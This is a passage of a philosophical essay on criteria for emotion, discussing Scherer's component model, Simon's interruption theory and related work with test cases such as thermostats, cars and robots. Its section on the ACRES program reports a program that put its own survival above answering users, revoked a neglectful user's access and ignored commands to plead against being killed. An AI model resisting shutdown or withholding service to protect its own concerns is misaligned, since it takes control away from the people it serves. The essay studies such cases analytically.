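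The problem for the criterion gets worse if, as a defender could also say, these are experiments on moods. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* draws the usual distinction, in which an emotion is closely tied to a specific event and a mood reflects the cumulative effect of many events. Moods last longer than emotions, so if moods often fail to change learning, it is hard to insist that every passing emotion must change it.

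A better defence is that mild emotions have only small effects on attention, learning and decisions. The criterion would then require a state that would change all three if it were strong enough, as irritation does when it grows into rage. This version still covers the smile and the flash of irritation, but it is much harder to test, because an experimenter who finds no effect can always say that the emotion was too weak. The defence also doesn't help with Eldar and Niv's players with stable moods. According to their model, wins and losses changed these players' moods without detectably changing how they valued later rewards, and it would be odd to say that only the moodier players had been pleased to win.

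Adolphs and Andler's looser approach handles such cases better, since it lets an emotion lack this feature. If a person can be pleased without any detectable change in how they learn, then likewise a machine's failure to reorganize its processing doesn't by itself show that it has no emotion.

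## Synchronized changes in appraisal, body, expression and action

Synchronization requires that appraisal (the evaluation of an event), physiology, expression and readiness to act change together during an episode. For example, when a dog lunges at a walker from behind a gate, the walker gasps, their heart speeds up, their eyes widen and they step back, all within about a second. Synchronization concerns the timing of these changes, whereas global modulation concerns how many processes one state changes.

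In *What are emotions?*, the psychologist Klaus Scherer (2005) defines an emotion as an episode in which all or most of an organism's five subsystems undergo linked, synchronized changes because the organism has evaluated an internal or external event as relevant to its major concerns. Each subsystem has its own function and contributes one component of the emotion.

| Component | Job | In the walker | In a thermostat |
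|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | Evaluate events | Judges the dog dangerous | Compares temperature with the set point |
| Bodily changes | Regulate the body | Faster heartbeat | None |
| Action tendency | Prepare and direct action | Urge to step back | Closes the switch |
| Expression | Communicate the reaction | Gasp, wide eyes | None |
| Feeling | Monitor the internal state | Fear | None |

Even on this generous reading, an ordinary thermostat has only two of the five components, which isn't "most". The definition also refers to organisms, which would exclude every machine. But that exclusion, like a requirement about ancestry, doesn't depend on what the machine's states do. The definition doesn't strictly require feeling, because the other four components already count as "most".

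### A sequence of checks

In Scherer's component process model, appraisal drives the other subsystems through a series of checks. Scherer (2013), in *The evolutionary origin of multimodal synchronization in emotional expression*, lists four:

1. Relevance: whether the event is new, pleasant or unpleasant, and whether it bears on the organism's goals.
2. Implications: what the event will mean for the organism's needs, goals and values.
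3. Coping potential: whether the organism can deal with those consequences.
4. Normative significance: whether the event respects or violates norms.

Each result should have its own effect on the face and voice, and the effects add up. The dog's sudden movement should raise the walker's brows and interrupt their speech with a sharp breath. Because the event is also bad for the walker's goals, their voice should become tense. The third check separates anger from fear. If the walker feels able to drive the dog off, their brows should lower, their lips should tighten and their voice should be full. If they feel nearly powerless, their brows should rise, their mouth should stretch and their voice should be thin.

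The checks repeat as events unfold, so the walker may calm down after noticing that the gate is shut. Moors et al. (2013), in *Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, point out that the other components also feed back on appraisal, either directly or by changing the situation. For example, a pounding heart might make the dog seem more dangerous, while stepping back reduces the danger.

With this much feedback, the overall pattern emerges from the subsystems' effects on one another rather than from a stored plan. Scherer (2009), in *Emotions are emergent processes*, argues that a virtual agent with humanlike emotional displays needs this kind of architecture, and recommends modelling emotion as a nonlinear dynamic system, in which effects need not be proportional to their causes. The psychologist Silvan Tomkins had proposed a simpler theory, in which people inherit a small number of emotion programs,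 each automatically producing its own set of reactions when the right conditions trigger it.

### Parts that can work separately

A manufacturer could cheaply add the components the thermostat lacks. Suppose a new model has a pump that raises the water pressure, a display that turns blue and a chip that logs what the device is doing. When the room cools, the sensor, switch, pump, display and log all change within a fraction of a second. If each counts as a subsystem, the thermostat's subsystems are more closely synchronized than those of any frightened walker.

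In a simple controller whose display turns blue whenever its switch closes, and at no other time, the parts always change together. Scherer argues that an organism's subsystems, by contrast, work independently much of the time, and that emotions are special because the subsystems become coordinated. According to *A new approach for the quantification of synchrony* (2015), basic emotion theories similarly predict that bodily responses are less closely associated at rest than during an emotion.

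The criterion should therefore require coordination to *rise* during the episode. If 0 means the parts vary independently and 1 means they move in lockstep, a person might go from 0.1 at rest to 0.5 during a fright. The improved thermostat stays at 1 all day, so this version excludes it because its coordination never rises. That is a better reason than a shortage of components, but the rise still has to be measurable.

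### How researchers measure synchronization

Researchers usually call synchronization between components "coherence". During an event, they record signals such as ratings of feeling, facial movements, heart rate and sweating, and calculate how strongly each pair is correlated. A correlation of 1 means that two signals rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

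Researchers have to make these comparisons within each person. Suppose Anna's heart rate rises from 60 to 70 beats a minute as her fear rises from 2 to 8 on a ten-point scale, while Ben's rises from 80 to 90 as his fear rises from 1 to 5. Each person's responses are fully coherent if heart rate and fear rise in step. But at their peaks, Ben has a faster heart rate and less fear than Anna, so comparing the two people would suggest that fear slows the heart.

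Signals also have different delays. A face can react in under a second, but sweat takes a second or more to appear on the skin. Researchers can allow for this by shifting one signal in time:

*r*(*k*) = correlation between *x*(*t*) and *y*(*t* + *k*)

Here *k* is the delay. If sweating follows changes in facial expression by three seconds, the two may look unrelated at *k* = 0 and match closely at *k* = 3. But a researcher who tries many delays and reports the best one will find some coherence by chance, so they must run the same search on a period without emotion.

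Scherer and Moors (2019) note in *The Emotion Process* that most research has related only two components at a time. This seriously limits the evidence for a definition that requires at least three. Appraisals and action tendencies are also harder to record than heartbeats, because researchers have to infer them from reaction times or ask people about them.

### Weak coherence in people

One of the best-known tests only partly supports the theory. In *The Tie That Binds?*, Mauss and colleagues (2005) measured people's feelings, facial behaviour and bodily responses second by second during a film that caused both amusement and sadness. Feelings and facial behaviour were closely associated, but bodily responses were only modestly associated with either. People who felt more intense amusement showed more coherence between face and body, but people who felt more intense sadness did not.

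Faces are a less reliable guide to other emotions. In *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression*, Reisenzein and colleagues (2013) reviewed laboratory experiments on adults and found high coherence between amusement and smiling, but surprise and disgust produced their traditional expressions in only a minority of cases. The limited evidence on anger and fear also pointed to low coherence. In eight experiments on surprise that Reisenzein and other colleagues published in 2006, 4 to 25 per cent of participants showed a surprised expression, and most of those only raised their eyebrows.

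Scherer concedes that the research literature contains less evidence of coherence than his theory predicts. He attributes this partly to researchers studying only the face, and partly to people trying to control what they show. Control can't be the whole explanation, because most participants in the surprise experiments believed their faces had shown strong surprise, which would be unlikely if they had been trying to hide it. The 2013 review also concluded that neither inhibition nor weak emotion seemed to explain the mismatches.

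Bodily responses vary too. In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, Siegel and colleagues (2018) combined 202 studies of responses such as heart rate and sweating. About 59 per cent of the bodily measures increased on average across emotion categories, but the pattern didn't clearly distinguish the emotions, and responses within a single category varied considerably. This variation counts more against Tomkins's fixed programs than against Scherer's model, which predicts different responses whenever people appraise events differently. The studies compared average responses, so they don't show whether each person's heart, face and feelings changed together.

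Scherer thinks the clearest cases are "affect bursts", brief reactions that are over before anyone can control them. His example is a diner who sees a hairy black worm crawl out of an oyster. The diner jerks their head away, screws up their face and lets out a noise. When telling the story later, the diner may say "yuck" and pull a disgusted face, but Scherer counts this as a conventional signal with very little real synchronization. He doesn't use "synchronized" to mean "simultaneous", since the parts of a genuine burst start in a graduated order, following the appraisal checks, while the parts of a conventional signal all start at once.

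Scherer and Ellgring found that when actors portrayed emotions, certain facial expressions, ways of speaking and gestures occurred together, such as smiling and rapid speech. But actors know which signals an audience expects to see together, so they are a doubtful source of evidence.

Newer work tries to measure all the components at once. *Computational imaging during video game playing shows dynamic synchronization* (2020) calculated a synchronization index from behavioural and bodily measures of each component, taken while people played games in a brain scanner. The brain regions whose activity followed this index overlapped substantially with regions the researchers had identified separately, from synchronization within the brain. This overlap makes it more likely that both measures reflect something real, but it doesn't show how much synchronization an emotion needs.

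Nobody has settled how much synchronization an emotion requires. Scherer told Scarantino (2015), in the interview *The Component Process Model of Emotion, and the Power of Coincidences*, that the field lacked the statistical tools to measure synchrony across subsystems. He considers such tools essential for finding the threshold at which an emotion begins. A high threshold would exclude many human emotions, including most of the surprise in those eight experiments if a matching facial expression were required. A low one would count ordinary fluctuations as emotions. No threshold can exclude machines as a class, because an engineer can synchronize a machine's parts almost perfectly.

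### Components as parts or as effects

Anderson and Adolphs avoid the threshold problem by rejecting the premise in Scherer's definition that a racing heart, a gasp and a step backwards are parts of the emotion itself. They treat an emotion as a central state of the nervous system that causes these changes. Baciadonna and colleagues likewise define emotions as central states that induce coordinated changes.

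The difference matters when a component is missing. If a drug paralysed the walker's muscles but left the walker awake, there would be no gasp and no step backwards. Scherer's definition can still count this as fear, because appraisal, bodily changes, feeling and the urge to move remain. Under that definition, if more components failed, too few would eventually remain for an emotion. On the rival view, the fear could be complete even if every route from the central state to the rest of the body were blocked.

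A central state can also exist when coherence is weak. Suppose a state *S* drives two responses, and each response also varies for unrelated reasons. Heart rate depends on posture and breathing, for instance, and the face on who is watching. If these other influences are independent of *S* and of each other, and equally large for both responses, then

correlation between the responses = variance of *S* / (variance of *S* + variance of the other influences)

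If the other influences have three times the variance of *S*, the correlation is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, even though *S* affects both responses every time. If the emotion becomes more intense and *S* varies twice as widely, the variance of *S* quadruples and the correlation rises to 4/(4 + 3), or about 0.57. This fits what Mauss and colleagues found for amusement, but not what they found for sadness.

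Correlations are therefore poor evidence against a central state. Anderson and Adolphs instead propose an "acid test" in which researchers interfere with the suspected state and see whether its outputs change in parallel. They base the test on genetic studies of the fruit fly's body clock, in which altering components of the clock itself changed many daily rhythms together, while altering one output changed only that rhythm. They cite similar evidence from mammals, in which manipulating part of the amygdala alters the behaviour, hormones and involuntary bodily responses associated with fear. In flies, activating or silencing a small cluster of neurons shifted several kinds of aggressive behaviour in the same direction.

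This is a much better experiment than filming faces, but a system can pass the test just by having a central state with several outputs. The body clock passes and isn't an emotion, so Anderson and Adolphs still need their other criteria to determine whether a state is emotional.

*The Emergence of Emotion* takes a view between these two. It treats fear as a stable pattern that people's brains and bodies settle into as they deal with threats, and uses "emotion" for both the goal state and its associated responses. This view gives the central state a role in organizing the responses, but it doesn't supply a threshold either.

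### A car that braces for a crash

Many modern cars can brake by themselves to avoid a collision. Imagine one that also tightens the seat belts and sounds a warning. It is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres

If the lorry pulls out 30 metres ahead, the car can still stop. At 15 metres, the car will hit the lorry at nearly 13 metres per second even with full braking, so it also prepares the airbags.

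The car's computer carries out simple versions of three of Scherer's checks. It detects an object in its path, predicts a collision and calculates whether braking will prevent it. It doesn't check norms, but fear of a lorry doesn't seem to need that check. Braking is an action, the warning communicates with people nearby, the tightened belts prepare the car's "body", and sensors monitor all of this. The car therefore has four or five of the components, depending on whether monitoring without feeling counts.

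Unlike the improved thermostat, the car also passes the stricter test, because its parts normally work separately. It brakes at traffic lights without tightening the belts, and sounds a warning about an open door without braking. The parts act together only in an emergency. Braking also provides feedback, because it reduces the car's speed and so changes the next calculation. This is the indirect kind of feedback that Moors et al. describe. An engineer could add the direct kind by programming the car to calculate a longer stopping distance when its brakes are hot.

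Someone might object that the car merely runs a program, whereas synchronization in people emerges from many interacting processes. That distinction would exclude the car, but it would also exclude human fear if Tomkins were right about inherited programs. Whether a person has been afraid shouldn't depend on whether he was right. The distinction also wouldn't exclude a robot whose braking, posture and signalling systems had learned to coordinate without a central program.

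The acid test doesn't rule out the car either. If a technician sets the computer's estimate of the distance to the lorry too low, the car brakes, tightens its belts and sounds its warning too early. If the technician disconnects the loudspeaker, only the warning disappears. So the estimate of danger is a central state with several effects. The car still fails other criteria, such as generalization, if it drives no more carefully at the next junction after a near miss.

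### Animals with few means of expression

A mussel has fewer of Scherer's components than the car. It has no face or voice, and when something disturbs it, the main thing an observer can see is the shell closing. Its heart also slows while the shell is shut, which counts as a bodily change. Even if detecting the disturbance counts as appraisal, the mussel has at most three components. Perhaps mussels don't have emotions, but the lack of a face seems a poor reason to think so. Requiring expression favours social animals with mobile bodies, and it also favours cars with loudspeakers over animals that have no voice.

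An animal can show many responses that all belong to one component. Baciadonna and colleagues describe sea slugs that learned to associate a neutral stimulus with something unpleasant. Their defences became stronger. They pulled in the head and siphon, released ink, moved away and ate less. These behaviours are coordinated, but they are all actions, and the reviewers don't regard them as enough to show an emotional state. Measurements of the slugs' hearts or hormones would add a different component, which is more useful than another action.

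The central-state view makes it easier to attribute emotion to the mussel, because an animal could have a central emotional state with hardly any way to express it. However, the acid test can't confirm such a state from the mussel's behaviour, because it needs several outputs to compare, so researchers would have to look for other effects inside the animal.

### Whether appraisal does the real work

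Synchronization without appraisal is common. Someone who runs for a bus breathes harder, sweats, goes red and feels the strain, and these changes rise and fall together more reliably than the signs of most emotions. A sneeze briefly takes over the face, voice, chest and attention. Scherer's definition excludes both because the changes don't result from evaluating an event as relevant to a major concern. In these cases appraisal, rather than synchronization, separates emotion from non-emotion.

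Appraisal can also occur with little synchronization. In *What are emotions?*, Scherer proposes that liking a food involves a strong appraisal of its pleasantness but very low synchronization. He assigns low synchronization to moods and very high synchronization to emotions such as fear and anger. So synchronization might distinguish a full emotion from a preference, although Scherer assumed these ratings rather than measuring them.

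Appraisal also explains why one event can cause different emotions. Scherer and Moors report that more than 3,000 working adults imagined overhearing two friends say unpleasant things about them at a party. About 43 per cent said they would feel anger, 38 per cent sadness, 24 per cent contempt and 14 per cent good humour, with some choosing more than one. People may be wrong about how they would react, but the event alone clearly doesn't determine their answers. An experiment that Scherer described to Scarantino provides more direct evidence. Scherer, Gentsch and Grandjean manipulated whether events helped people's goals and how much power people had to cope. Brain activity responded first and particular facial muscles slightly later, as the model predicts, though Scherer still calls this evidence indirect.

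If the definition relies mainly on appraisal, though, the thermostat becomes harder to exclude. Comparing the room's temperature with a set point is a primitive check of whether things are going as they should. A more elaborate thermostat could predict whether the boiler will warm the room by evening and alert the owner if it won't, which is a crude check of coping potential. The definition can still exclude the thermostat by denying that a cold room is one of its "major concerns", but then, like the bare functional definition, it needs to explain what it means for something to matter to a system. One possible test is whether a concern can interrupt the pursuit of others, which an ordinary thermostat fails because it has only one target.

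## Competing goals and limited resources

Unlike a thermostat, a mouse has to choose between goals such as eating, drinking, keeping warm, finding a mate and avoiding owls. It can't do all of these at once, and some, such as escaping an owl, can't be put off. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, argued that emotion is the mechanism that interrupts what a mind is doing when something more urgent comes up.

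### Simon's argument

Simon was answering the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained that computer models of thought had no emotions and pursued one goal, whereas people nearly always have several motives at once. Simon agreed that existing programs had this fault, and argued that the same kind of model could include both emotion and multiple motives. The argument runs as follows:

1. A mind can do only a few things at a time.
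2. It has many needs.
3. Its surroundings produce threats and opportunities that it can't predict, and some of them require a quick response.
4. It therefore needs a mechanism that notices urgent needs and interrupts whatever is in progress.
5. Emotion is that mechanism.

Simon states that mental processes can affect only about seven familiar items, such as digits or short words, in about a tenth of a second, roughly the time a simple reflex takes. People's narrow span of attention is one reason to believe in this limit. Simon also argues that if many parts of a mind worked in parallel and depended on one another, something would have to coordinate them, and that coordinator would have to work through its tasks one after another.

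A mind can handle many needs without emotion by putting its goals in a queue. It works on one goal until it succeeds, does well enough, runs out of time or runs out of things to try, and then starts on the next. Simon thinks a queue works if the needs together take up only a small part of the available time and each goal joins the queue early enough. Hunger, for example, has to start while the animal still has enough reserves to last until it finds food.

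A queue fails when something can't wait. If a mouse with a strict queue starts ten minutes of feeding and an owl appears after two, the mouse won't start to escape for another eight minutes. To avoid this, some part of the mind has to keep watch almost continuously and be able to interrupt the current activity. Simon allows bodily needs and thoughts to interrupt as well as outside events, so a person can break off a conversation on remembering a pan left on the stove.

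The step from interruption to emotion is the weakest. Simon notes that sudden, intense stimuli disrupt the brain's electrical rhythms, arouse the body and usually lead people to report feelings. This is good evidence that emotions interrupt, but it doesn't show that every interruption is an emotion. One of Simon's own examples is EPAM, a program that simulated rote learning and stopped working on one syllable when the next appeared, and hardly anybody would call that interruption an emotion. Hunger also interrupts once it passes a threshold, so the mechanism covers a state that Adolphs excludes. Simon also concedes that the theory probably doesn't explain the intense emotion people feel when listening to music, because that bodily arousal doesn't come from an interruption.

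### Starting from a problem

Anderson and Adolphs's list describes what emotion states are like, but doesn't explain why an animal should have them. Simon starts from a problem and works out what would solve it. His argument doesn't depend on observing animals, and it also applies to a robot with many goals, one processor and dangerous surroundings, which would need a way to interrupt itself. A thermostat doesn't need one because it has a single goal and no other activity to interrupt, and this is a better reason for excluding it than most people's desire to do so.

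The argument also leads to predictions. Emotion should be most common where important things happen unexpectedly, and Simon thinks this is why people are so emotional around other people, who are the most active and unpredictable part of their surroundings. Practice should make people calmer. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off conversation to watch the road, while an experienced cyclist can talk and balance at the same time and shows less emotion. Interruptions should also affect what an animal learns. A hungry rat searching a maze for food may learn where it gets shocks, because a shock redirects its attention, but a hungrier rat should be harder to distract and so learn less about where the shocks occur.

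Simon supports these predictions mostly with everyday observations, and not all of the predictions are definite. As people grow up, they learn to notice more social signals that call for a response, which should make them more emotional in company. They also learn to anticipate what others will do, which should make them less emotional. Simon admits that the theory doesn't predict which effect will be stronger.

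A system can lack what it needs. A robot vacuum cleaner with no stair sensor needs something to interrupt it at the top of a staircase, but that need doesn't give it fear. Simon's argument suggests which systems would benefit from emotion, but an observer still has to check whether they have it.

### Emotion as a side effect

Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, traced emotion to the way motives interact. An event that fulfils or violates one motive, or triggers a new one, can disturb the processes that other motives have started. For instance, someone waiting for a medical test result may read the same page four times without taking it in.

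Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, says that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs mechanisms that can interrupt or alter its other processes. These mechanisms make emotional states possible, but it doesn't follow that the robot needs those states. Similarly, a car needs wheels that turn freely, which makes skidding possible, but it doesn't need to skid. Many readers took the earlier paper to claim that a robot must have emotions to be intelligent, which Sloman says is a misreading.

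Sloman calls one such mechanism an alarm. It reacts quickly to simple patterns, but its speed makes it relatively stupid, so it sometimes takes over when careful thought would have done better. Sloman also uses the distinction between a mechanism and its side effects to challenge Damasio's well-known argument that intelligence requires emotion. Damage to the frontal lobes impairs both, but that could be because both depend on the same machinery.

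Simon's argument implies that a busy robot in a dangerous place needs emotions, while Sloman's implies only that it will be capable of them, even if it would be better off without them.

Grief seems to fit Sloman's account better than Simon's. Simon's interruptions meet urgent needs, but a bereaved person who has worked normally all morning may be unable to concentrate in the afternoon, although nothing urgent has happened. Sloman describes grief as a lasting disposition that shows only occasionally, when something reminds the person of the loss or when other demands on attention ease. In *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) describe a filter that keeps less insistent motives from claiming attention while the mind is busy. Grief would then be a motive that repeatedly gets past this filter. In *Mental Perturbance*, Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska similarly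 treat repetitive, unwanted thought as a neglected feature of emotional episodes, and connect it with a loss of control over one's mental processes.

### Switching goals and staying switched

An interruption explains how an emotion starts, but not why it continues. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) give the example of someone who is alone in a house watching television and hears a door open. Fright interrupts the watching, and the person then stays wary for a while. They conclude that an emotion has to replace one priority with another and keep the new priority in place until the person has dealt with it or given up.

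They suggest that the brain does this with a crude kind of signal. Most messages in the mind have a content, such as "the noise came from the back door". An emotion signal has none. It spreads through the system like a hormone, switches some processes on and others off, and holds them that way. This is quick because nothing has to reason about the best response before the system starts preparing for one. Emotions occur at points where a plan starts to go noticeably better or worse:

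| What happens to the plan | Emotion | What the system does next |
|---|---|---|
| Its smaller goals are succeeding | Happiness | Continues, adjusting as necessary |
| A major plan fails, or its goal is lost | Sadness | Does nothing, or looks for a new plan |
| Something threatens survival | Anxiety | Stops and watches, or escapes |
| Something blocks it | Anger | Tries harder, or attacks |
| Something tastes foul | Disgust | Rejects it or withdraws |

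Simon's theory covers emotions that interrupt a plan, but the table also includes happiness, in which a person continues with the same plan. The table also explains how the two jobs fit with persistence, which the 2014 list includes without explanation. If an animal forgot the owl as soon as it stopped feeding, the animal would start feeding again.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird use the theory to argue that insects and car-assembly robots lack emotions. In insects and robots, they say, a particular cue triggers a particular action, whereas an emotion leaves a mammal some choice among a small range of actions. A frightened mammal might freeze, run or fight. The distinction is reasonable, but later evidence counts against their view of insects. If the test is a lasting state with several possible responses, the flies in Gibson's shadow experiment seem to pass it.

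### Control precedence in a database program

The Dutch psychologist Nico Frijda used the term "control precedence" for an emotion's tendency to take priority over a person's other aims. *On the Possibility of Robots Having Emotions* (Hamilton, 2014) gives the example of someone who is insulted during a conversation. The urge to retaliate overrides whatever the person was about to say. The urge is fairly flexible, since the person could act on it by answering back, hitting the speaker or walking out.

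Frijda and Swagerman built this idea into ACRES, a program described in their paper *Can computers feel?* (1987). ACRES answered questions about a database, but it also had ranked "concerns". Staying alive came first, followed by prompt, accurate and varied input. Answering the user's questions ranked below these, and switching a debugging display on and off came last. A user who neglected its concerns first lost permission to change the database, then permission to read it.

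*Analysis of a model of emotions*, by Moffat, Frijda and Phaf, reproduces a session in which a user kept the program ACRES waiting and repeatedly entered the same command. When asked to name its last emotion, ACRES reported self-hatred at 89 per cent, anger at 88 and disgust at 79. When the user typed "kill", it printed an appeal for its life. The user then entered an ordinary command, but ACRES ignored it and repeated the appeal until the user typed "live".

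The program therefore put its most important concern ahead of a new request, and its users found the messages plausible enough that some typed faster. But Moffat and colleagues checked the code and found that ACRES treated emotional and unemotional concerns the same way. The top four counted as emotional only because their importance was above an arbitrary threshold. Raising the threshold would have made a complaint about spelling mistakes count as a routine request without changing how the program handled it.

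ACRES was also poor at settling conflicts between its concerns. If a user quickly typed the same command over and over, the program praised the user for not keeping it waiting and complained about the lack of variety at the same time. Moffat and colleagues blame its separate planning module, which planned how to satisfy one concern without checking the plan against the others. They recommend checking plans against every concern before the system acts. Such checks could also explain how people restrain emotions, as when someone furious with their boss remembers that they need the job.

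To replace the arbitrary threshold, Moffat and colleagues propose that an emotion arises when the usual response to a need fails, or seems likely to fail, and dealing with the need takes a lot of effort. A hungry animal looks for food, and at that stage its hunger is only a motivation. If the animal finds none, it may become angry or determined, and later despair. If somebody then feeds it, it feels relief, although it may be no hungrier than when it set out.

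This distinction is more useful than a threshold, but it doesn't exclude every heating system. A heat-pump thermostat turns on its electric back-up heater when its usual response has failed, and the back-up uses much more power. But the thermostat has no other goal to set aside when the room is cold.

### Keeping two needs within bounds

In the simplest conflict between goals, an agent has two needs, such as energy and warmth, and can attend to only one at a time. Roboticists call this the two-resource problem. Emmet Spier and David McFarland studied it in 1997, and in 2004 Orlando Avila-García and Lola Cañamero extended it to robots that competed for the same resources. They used hormone-like feedback to adjust how the robots chose their actions.

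A small made-up example shows the difficulty. An agent eats at one place and warms itself at another, a five-minute walk away. Each need has a deficit that falls by 3 a minute while the agent is attending to it and rises by 1 a minute otherwise. The agent dies if either deficit reaches 50. It starts at the food with an energy deficit of 26 and a warmth deficit of 25.

Suppose the agent always serves the larger need. It eats for one minute, which lowers its energy deficit to 23 while its warmth deficit rises to 26. Warmth is now the larger need, so the agent walks five minutes to the heater and arrives with an energy deficit of 28 and a warmth deficit of 31. After a minute there, the deficits are 29 and 28, so it walks back to the food. Researchers call this dithering. The agent spends ten of every twelve minutes walking, and both deficits grow by 8 on each round trip.

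The solution is to give the current need a bonus, so that the agent switches only when the other deficit is at least 10 points larger. With this bonus, the agent eats for three minutes before leaving, and later visits last six minutes. The table lists the energy deficit first and the warmth deficit second.

| Minute | Always serves the larger need | Stays until the other is 10 larger |
|---|---|---|
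| 0 | 26, 25 | 26, 25 |
| 12 | 34, 33 | 26, 21 |
| 24 | 42, 41 | 18, 25 |
| 36 | 50, 49 (dead) | 26, 13 |

With the bonus, neither deficit ever goes above 33. A household thermostat with two switching points uses the same trick.

Too much persistence is worse than none. With a bonus of 50, the agent would stay by the food after eating its fill and die of cold after 25 minutes, sooner than the agent that dithered. An agent with more than one need therefore has to be able both to stick to a goal and to abandon it, the two functions that Oatley and Johnson-Laird attribute to emotion.

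Instead of using the bonus, the agent could weigh each need by how close its resource is. If a resource five minutes away counts for half, then after one minute of eating the agent compares 23 for food with 13 for warmth, and keeps eating. It leaves after four minutes, when the figures are 14 and 14.5. This agent needs no lasting internal preference for its current goal, because being near the food is enough to keep it eating. An animal finishing its meal before moving on is therefore weak evidence of a persistent state inside it.

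An agent can manage competing needs such as hunger and cold without emotion. These needs build up slowly, so the agent can handle them with a queue or a bonus. In Simon's theory, emotion becomes necessary when a predator suddenly appears near the food.

More recent programs rearrange goals using variables that their designers call emotions. Li and colleagues describe NEMO, a system for robots that help in health care and education, in which an "emotion selector" changes the order of the robot's subtasks. Another model, EMA, updates its simulated emotions as threats appear and its goals get closer or further away, and these emotions determine whether it keeps, changes or abandons a goal. Both designs follow Simon in using emotion to manage goals. But a programmer could rename the variable "priority" and the robot would behave exactly as before, so the name is no evidence that the robot has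 an emotion.

### Interrupts, valves and bacteria

Computers already had interrupts when Simon wrote. When a key press or a network message needs attention, the processor receives a signal, saves its place in the program it is running, runs a short routine to handle the signal, and returns to the program. An urgent signal can interrupt the handling of a less urgent one. This meets both of Simon's requirements, since the machine detects the event and sets its current work aside. But it also happens many times a second on a computer that nobody is using, so it is very hard to believe that every such interruption is an emotion.

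Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory excludes most of these interrupts, because the processor returns to its earlier work almost at once and nothing else about the machine changes. A laptop whose battery is nearly flat is harder to exclude on this theory. The operating system suspends every program, saves their contents to disk and shuts the machine down until somebody plugs it in. One signal has replaced all the laptop's priorities, and the change lasts. Moffat and colleagues could still exclude the laptop, because its routine response works and takes little effort, but Simon's argument doesn't include that condition. A laptop with many programs, one battery and an unpredictable owner has the kind of problem Simon describes and a mechanism that solves it.

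Chemical plants settle conflicts between goals with override control, in which two controllers share one valve. Suppose steam heats a reactor, and the production controller's setting for the steam valve is 70 per cent open. A second controller protects the reactor from excessive pressure. Its setting is 80 per cent open for every bar that the pressure is below a limit of 10 bar, up to 100 per cent. A selector applies the lower of the two settings.

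At 8 bar, the pressure controller would allow the valve to open fully, so the valve opens to the 70 per cent set for production. At 9.5 bar, the pressure controller allows only 40 per cent, and the selector closes the valve to that level. Above about 9.1 bar, safety takes precedence over production until the pressure drops again. If control precedence means only that one aim comes before another when it matters more, the plant achieves it simply by comparing two numbers.

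Simon's argument gives a reason to treat the plant differently. The plant's two controllers run all the time, and neither has to stop calculating for the other to start. They compete for the valve but not for attention, so the plant doesn't need a mechanism that interrupts one calculation to run another. This difference is real, but it makes the verdict depend on how the controllers are implemented. If an engineer ran both on one slow chip and let high pressure interrupt the production program, the plant would meet Simon's description and still work the valve in much the same way.

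A bacterium can settle a conflict between aims without choosing one over the other. *E. coli* tumbles less often when it swims towards food and more often when it swims towards certain poisons. Both kinds of chemical act on the same signalling pathway, so when food and poison occur together, the rate of tumbling reflects their combined effect. If the poison has the stronger effect, the cell tends to move away. The food still affects the rate of tumbling as it does so, which means the cell never interrupts its feeding to escape.

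Adding the effects of the two chemicals works for the bacterium because both affect how often it tumbles. Adding would not help a mouse choose between eating a seed and running to its burrow, because it gains nothing from doing half of each. Interruption is useful when an animal's possible actions are too different to combine. So if the criterion requires only that a system settle conflicts among its goals, the bacterium and the chemical plant both pass. The stricter requirement of interruption excludes them but admits the laptop.

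### Fear with nothing to interrupt

The criterion may also exclude cases that seem to be emotions. A nervous passenger on a flight through bad weather, for example, may have spent the past hour doing nothing but worrying. The passenger is still afraid, even though the fear has already displaced everything else and there is no task left to interrupt, no rival aim to override and no action to take.

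Simon could reply that fear exists because people usually have many goals and little time, but that it can operate without those conditions, just as a smoke alarm rings in an empty house. That sensibly explains why fear evolved, but it means that goals don't have to compete in each episode. One could instead say that the passenger's fear *would* interrupt other activities if there were any. This describes a disposition of the fear itself, like a tendency to persist or to affect other responses, so the criterion starts to look like another item on the list.

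An animal with a single aim raises a related problem. A hypothetical creature might need no food, warmth or mate and only have to avoid being eaten. If it bolted at a shadow and stayed on guard afterwards, most people would call it frightened as readily as they would a mouse. A defender of the competing-goals criterion could divide the creature's one aim into hiding, running and keeping watch, but then a thermostat could have several goals too, such as warming the room and not wearing out the boiler. Simon recognizes that this way of counting goals is loose. He remarks that when a gentleman dresses for dinner, we could call his goal dining in a dinner jacket just as well as satisfying his hunger.

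Ample computing power is less of a problem for a criterion based on limited resources than it first seems. A robot could have a separate processor for every goal, so that watching for danger never took processing power away from planning a route. The limit that matters for such a robot is physical, because it has only one body and can't run in two directions at once.

The difficulty is sharper for Moffat and colleagues, who tie emotion to the drain on a system's resources and suggest that, at its crudest, mental effort in a computer is processing time. If so, moving an emotional program to a computer ten times as fast would cut its effort by nine-tenths and might leave it with no emotions, although it went through the same steps. This result is partly plausible, because people who can deal easily with a threat are less afraid of it, and a faster machine may have more time to find a way out.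 But if the danger also arrives ten times as fast, the program has no more time to spare than before. Effort therefore has to mean the share of the available time that a problem uses, not the amount of computing it takes.

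## Survival circuits and conscious feeling

The criteria so far concern what a state does, not how it feels. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux thinks no criterion of this kind can show that a creature is afraid, because fear is a conscious experience. He helped trace the pathways through which the amygdala makes a rat freeze at a tone it has learned to associate with a shock. That work helped make the amygdala famous as the brain's "fear centre", a description he has spent years trying to correct.

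### Circuits that respond to challenges

In *Rethinking the Emotional Brain*, LeDoux (2012) proposed the term "survival circuit" for a brain circuit that detects a challenge or an opportunity and controls the response to it. Animals have such circuits for at least five purposes: defence, energy and nutrition, fluid balance, body temperature and reproduction. LeDoux deliberately didn't match this list to the familiar emotions. It has no circuit for anger, for instance, because animals may attack to protect themselves, compete for a mate or catch food, and LeDoux assigns each kind of attack to a different circuit.

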